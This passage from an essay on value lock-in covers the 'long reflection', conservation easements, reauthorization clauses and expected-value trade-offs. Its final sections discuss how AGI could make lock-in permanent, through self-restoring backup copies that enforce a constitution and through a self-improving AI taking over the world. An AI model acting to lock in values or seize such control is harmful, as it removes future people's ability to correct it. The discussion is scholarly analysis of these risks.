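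One reply in that discussion is that the reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The answer, apparently from Hanson himself, is that if one ignores cost and coordination, it isn't clear that anything except total extinction is irreversible. Fisher and colleagues met the same difficulty with land that goes wild again at 0.2% a year. A useful rule has to forbid changes that would cost more than some limit to reverse, and ordinary social change will often exceed that limit.

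Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before an especially important decision. That is much closer to what Schubert and Garfinkel recommend, and it is a better use of the idea than a 10,000-year pause.

The long reflection is supposed to begin once humanity is safe, but *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the criticism that making humanity safe requires many of the decisions people were supposed to postpone. It adds that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open inevitably conflict.

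A thought experiment in MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) puts numbers on that conflict. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less diversity, making the future 5% worse at all later times. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future when people do avoid it, then the change in expected value is

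(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

If the future is initially worth 100, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still favor the government. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that Bostrom offered the principle only as a rule of thumb, so nobody can prove it false. MacAskill and Assadi's example still shows when following that rule leads to bad choices.

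The result depends on the 5% being permanent. If people could dissolve the government as soon as the danger had passed, and the future then went as well as it would have otherwise, they would get the safety and lose almost nothing. On these figures, the government is worth forming only if the chance of dissolving it is greater than 80%.

### When preservation closes the option

Keeping a place as it is can also take choices away from later people. Mahoney (2004), in *The Illusion of Perpetuity and the Preservation of Privately Owned Lands*, studies conservation easements, in which a landowner gives or sells a government or a charity the right to forbid building on the land, usually forever. A farmer who doesn't build a strip mall leaves the choice to whoever owns the farm next, but people praise him for protecting the land only when he makes it hard for the next owner to build one.

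American property law usually disfavors such control by past generations. For example, no state still recognizes the fee tail, a form of ownership that kept land in one family for generations. Mahoney finds it odd that lawyers are less wary of this control in conservation, even though conservation explicitly aims to stop later people from reconsidering.

She gives several reasons why they may want to. Ecologists may learn that housing does less harm to a protected forest than people thought, or that fertilizer from a protected farm is poisoning a river. New technology can also change why land is worth protecting. New York City bought land in the Catskills to keep its water clean because the alternative was a filtration plant costing $6–8 billion. Cheap filtration would remove that reason. People's tastes also change, and land changes even if nobody touches it.

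Protecting land in one place can also hinder conservation elsewhere. In Danby, Vermont, a mining company wanted to extract calcium carbonate from beneath a mountain, and residents objected to the blasting. But papermakers can use the mineral in place of wood fiber, so the mine might have spared many trees elsewhere. An easement signed before papermakers adopted that process could have ruled out the mine without anyone having weighed it against those trees.

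According to Mahoney, the cost of undoing a land decision includes changing both the legal arrangements and the land itself. The total is not necessarily lower for preserved land than for developed land. This is a good point about a field on the edge of a city, where a perpetual easement might take years of litigation to remove. It has less force at Hells Canyon, where the physical loss would be permanent.

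An easement can make preserving the canyon less valuable. Waiting was worth 105 because people who found the canyon worthless could still build the dam. If they must first spend c to lift an easement, and there is an even chance that they will want to, waiting is worth 105 − 0.5c, so building at once is better when c is above 10. If they can never lift it, preservation is worth only 80. Quasi-option value therefore supports leaving the canyon wild but not promising to leave it wild forever, since that promise removes the option to build.

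Some resistance to change can still be useful. A 20% chance that a later government would dam the canyon despite learning that it was valuable lowered the value of waiting from 105 to 100. An easement that prevented that mistake, but cost 4 to lift when people had good reason, would raise it to 103. The best protection in this example is one that later people can remove, but only with some difficulty.

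### Locking in only a way to change

MacAskill calls the general problem the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. One answer is to lock in as little as possible beyond a procedure that lets later people change the rest. MacAskill's own list of what to lock in includes free speech and political experiments, so that better ideas can emerge.

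MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorization clauses, which make a law or treaty expire unless people renew it. Suppose a law comes up for renewal every 20 years. If people renew a good law 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, the good law has a 60% chance of lasting 200 years and the bad one a 0.1% chance. But if people can't tell good laws from bad ones and renew both 80% of the time, both have the same 11% chance.

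What happens by default if a vote fails matters as much as the vote itself. Hanson feared that a small group could keep a long reflection going by refusing to end it. An expiry date would remove that danger, but it would let a small group end the reflection too soon by refusing to renew it. A planner has to decide which mistake would be worse and harder to correct.

No procedure is completely neutral, because somebody has to decide who may vote and on what. A majority could use a fair procedure to abolish the next election. Germany's constitution guards against this by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy, which locks in one value so that people can keep revising others. People who are not yet part of the procedure also depend on those who are. For example, MacAskill and Assadi expect that early decisions about the legal rights of digital beings could last.

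### Could AI make lock-in last?

Past rulers who wanted to fix their values forever had to rely on heirs, officials and scribes, who died, disagreed and made mistakes. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a human can, could remove these obstacles. It claims that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

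The argument relies on the fact that software can be copied exactly. According to MacAskill and Assadi, AI systems enforcing a constitution could store backups in many places and reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any century, and the system ends each century by restoring every copy to the version most of them share. The chance that most copies are corrupted in the same century at least once in a million years is about 95% with three copies and about 4 in a million with eleven.

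That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Having many copies offers no protection against a fault they all share, such as a badly written goal, or against an enemy who attacks them all at once. The calculation also covers only whether the text is preserved, not how it is interpreted. If a constitution requires the system to protect persons, the system still has to decide whether "persons" includes kinds of mind that the founders never imagined.

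MacAskill and Assadi describe a second route, through space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first group to settle a system may keep it, and preserve its own values there, indefinitely. They argue that defenders could have this advantage partly because the distances are enormous, targets light-years away are hard to hit, and defenders could make protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy what the attackers want. This is informed speculation about technology that doesn't exist.

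Lock-in could also begin before AGI exists. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a dictator who is secure for only ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, during which AGI arrives. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but they present this as a judgment and don't estimate either probability.

Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, and people keep having to alter it. In his review of MacAskill's book, he argues that the prediction of stable values requires a single power that keeps its own values fixed and takes over the world. He thinks the only scenario offered that could produce such a power is an AI that improves itself extremely fast, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to meet competing alien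 civilizations in about a billion years, though that is long enough to be effectively permanent for anyone living under its rule.

The examples of firms and nations are weaker than they look, because a firm cannot restore its founders from a backup copy. Hanson's better argument is that exact copying keeps an AI's values stable only if its goals are separate from the rest of what it knows, so that it can keep learning without its goals changing. If goals and knowledge are mixed, as they seem to be in people, the AI must either stop learning and become easier for rivals to outwit, or keep learning and risk its values drifting.

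In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own essay series, which argued that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel.

Even a modest chance of durable lock-in increases the expected harm from an early mistake. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend postponing decisions that risk lock-in where possible and improving them where not, for instance by ensuring that no single country or company controls the institutions that govern AGI. Hanson, however, thinks values will converge much faster if central bodies gain the power to regulate competition between them, so an authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might cause it. Some of the proposals need less central power than others. For example,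 several governments could agree to leave space unclaimed until a fixed date without creating a world government, although each would have to trust the others not to start claiming it early.
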